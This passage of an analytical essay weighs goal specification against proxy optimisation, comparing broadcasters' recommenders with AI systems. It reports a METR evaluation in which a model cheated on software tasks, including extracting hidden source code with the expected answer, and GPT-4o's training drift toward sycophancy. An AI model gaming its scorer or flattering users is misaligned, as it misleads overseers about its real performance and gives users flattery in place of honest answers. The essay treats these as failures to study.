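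Finally, a recommender can't tamper with its own scorer, as some AI models can. It influences which programmes get clicks, but it can't alter the count or look up the test data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out such tampering in 2022 because its models weren't capable enough, but expected that later ones might be. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

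People who think the shared difficulty lies in stating the goal can point out that it exists without any optimiser. Editors had to choose between giving opinions proportional or equal attention long before recommenders existed, and a more powerful system won't settle that choice. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems in giving a system its values. On this view, a more powerful optimiser would be welcome if its goal were right.

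The opposing argument is that people use imperfect proxies all the time with little harm until something optimises them hard. *Embedded Agency* also supports this side, explaining that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that the trouble comes from "optimizing too hard". In the two AI cases, a clear goal wasn't enough. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery, and training moved GPT-4o towards it anyway. In METR's tests, nobody disagreed about what it meant to solve a task.

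The OpenAI case is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The guidelines stated the goal in words, but the combined reward didn't express it, so the failure came in turning a stated goal into an objective, which broadcasters also find difficult. The METR case is stronger, because more discussion of what a good solution is would not have stopped a model that could find the answers. For public broadcasters, stating the goal is clearly the larger problem, since their systems are weak and their remits are contested. It is also a problem for general AI systems, but stronger optimisation makes each remaining gap in the goal more harmful, and developers must separately protect the scorer, which broadcasters have never had to do.

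A broadcaster could test for the two difficulties separately with little effort. It would raise the weight of one public value metric in steps, from zero to the maximum, and ask several editors to rate the resulting lists without knowing the weights. If the editors agreed and their ratings rose and then fell, the metric would be a usable proxy up to the weight at which the ratings peaked. If they disagreed about the lists even at low weights, the broadcaster would still have to decide what it wanted.
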